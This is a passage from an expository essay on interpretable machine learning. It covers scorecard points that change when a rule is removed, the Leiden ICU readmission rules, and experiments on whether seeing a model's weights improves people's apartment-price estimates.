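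| Rule | Points with both rules | Points with one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 | −1.78 |
| Patient is under 30 | +2.20 | – |
| Patient booked online | −0.69 | +0.76 |

Removing a rule to shorten a ruleset can change what the remaining rules appear to mean. Within each age group, patients who book online miss fewer appointments, so the online-booking rule has negative points (−0.69) when the ruleset also includes age. But most patients who book online are young, and young patients miss more appointments. Without the age rule, online booking is partly a proxy for youth, and its points become positive. Both rulesets summarize the data correctly, but the one with age is more accurate. A receptionist who has noticed that online bookings often end in no-shows might still reject the negative points as an error.

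*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives a scorecard for loan defaults that adds a point towards default for a high income. Something similar may have happened here, because the scorecard also contains conditions on payments, which may be related to income.

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people two models, each as an equation, a scorecard, a count of conditions, and a sentence listing which values should be high or low. For every format, 92–100% of answers about the effect of a single condition were correct, but the test couldn't show whether people have trouble with overlapping conditions. People with a background in finance or risk chose the sentence in 57% of cases and a format with points or counts in 29%. AI researchers chose the sentence in 18% of cases and points or counts in 72%. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, described by Fürnkranz and colleagues, doctors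 rejected the rules of a decision tree as too short and preferred a display that listed weighted evidence for and against a diagnosis.

### The Leiden intensive-care rules

At Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, computer scientists and intensive-care researchers learned rules to help doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, used the method that Yang and van Leeuwen had developed for unordered rules. From 550 columns of data on 9,737 patients, it selected five rules:

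| Rule | Patients | Back in intensive or medium care within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1 AND median breathing rate on the last day at least 23.5 | 494 | 22.3% |
| Longest clotting time at least 43.1 AND average urea at least 16.3 | 548 | 19.9% |
| Average white blood cell count on the last day at least 20.8 | 464 | 16.2% |
| At least 6 potassium tests on the first day AND not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1,979 | 13.1% |
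| At least 2 platelet tests on the first day AND last urea below 9.2 AND admitted after heart or chest surgery | 3,922 | 1.9% |
| No rule applies | 3,220 | 5.9% |

On new patients, the rules had an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.752 for gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree reached 0.686 with 27 rules, and an older rule learner reached 0.647 with 846.

As in the flight-delay example, a case that satisfies several rules gets the rate for everyone who satisfies any of them, so warning signs don't add up as they would in a points system. Suppose 200 patients satisfied both of the first two rules, and 30% of them returned. The prediction for such a patient would be about 19%, lower than for someone who satisfies only one of the rules. The method tries to avoid this by favouring rules that cover patients with similar risks when the rules overlap.

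Yang and colleagues added a clinical interpretation to each rule. For example, high urea and fast breathing may indicate respiratory failure, kidney trouble that the body is compensating for, or both. Since one rule can have several sensible interpretations, an expert could easily explain even a false rule that sounds right. The fourth rule depends on how often staff tested potassium. Yang and colleagues suggest that frequent testing reflects concern about an unstable patient, so the rule might stop working if the hospital changed its testing routine.

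People who read the rules also can't see what the data left out. The researchers had no record of which patients had orders not to resuscitate or intubate them. Such patients don't return to intensive care, so they appear in the data as successful discharges even if they die on the ward.

Leiden University's *Doctors need an AI model they can understand* (2026) reports that the model "is proving to work" and gives doctors a risk assessment they can follow, but it gives no figures on the doctors' decisions. In the paper, Yang and colleagues write that nobody had yet studied how users respond to the rules, and that such a study is needed before doctors use them to make decisions. The project is good evidence that specialists can interpret five short rules, but it is not yet evidence that the rules lead to better discharges.

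### Whether a visible model improves decisions

The most serious objection to readable models is that they may make people more confident without improving their decisions. Ghassemi and colleagues warned that explanations of black boxes could falsely reassure people, but this objection applies even when a person can see the exact calculation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight columns, and participants either saw the weights or didn't. The two-column version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers had chosen nearly all so that both versions predicted the same price.

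People who saw the two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight columns, although following the model would have made them more accurate. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the worst estimates of their own among the four groups with a model. The weight for the total number of rooms was negative, because the model also counted bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this confused people, much as the points for online booking might.

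The model's biggest mistake was pricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The exception was the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth experiment, the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

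There is less evidence that visible weights raise confidence. In the first experiment, people who saw two weights were 0.25 points more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-column black box. The second experiment found no significant difference.

Defenders of readable models can reply that checking a model is a different task from using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the weights, where anyone searching for flaws can see that $350,000 per bathroom will lead to bad predictions. Their participants saw the same number but were focused on pricing apartments. The researchers who found the asthma rule were also checking a model rather than using it to treat patients.

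This is a good argument for having experts inspect a ruleset before anyone uses it, but not for showing doctors the rules during every decision. For everyday use, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's details until someone requests them. Their participants were laypeople, and intensive-care doctors might notice more. The Leiden team could test this by having doctors record their own judgment of each patient, then showing half the doctors only the predicted risk and the other half the risk with its rule.
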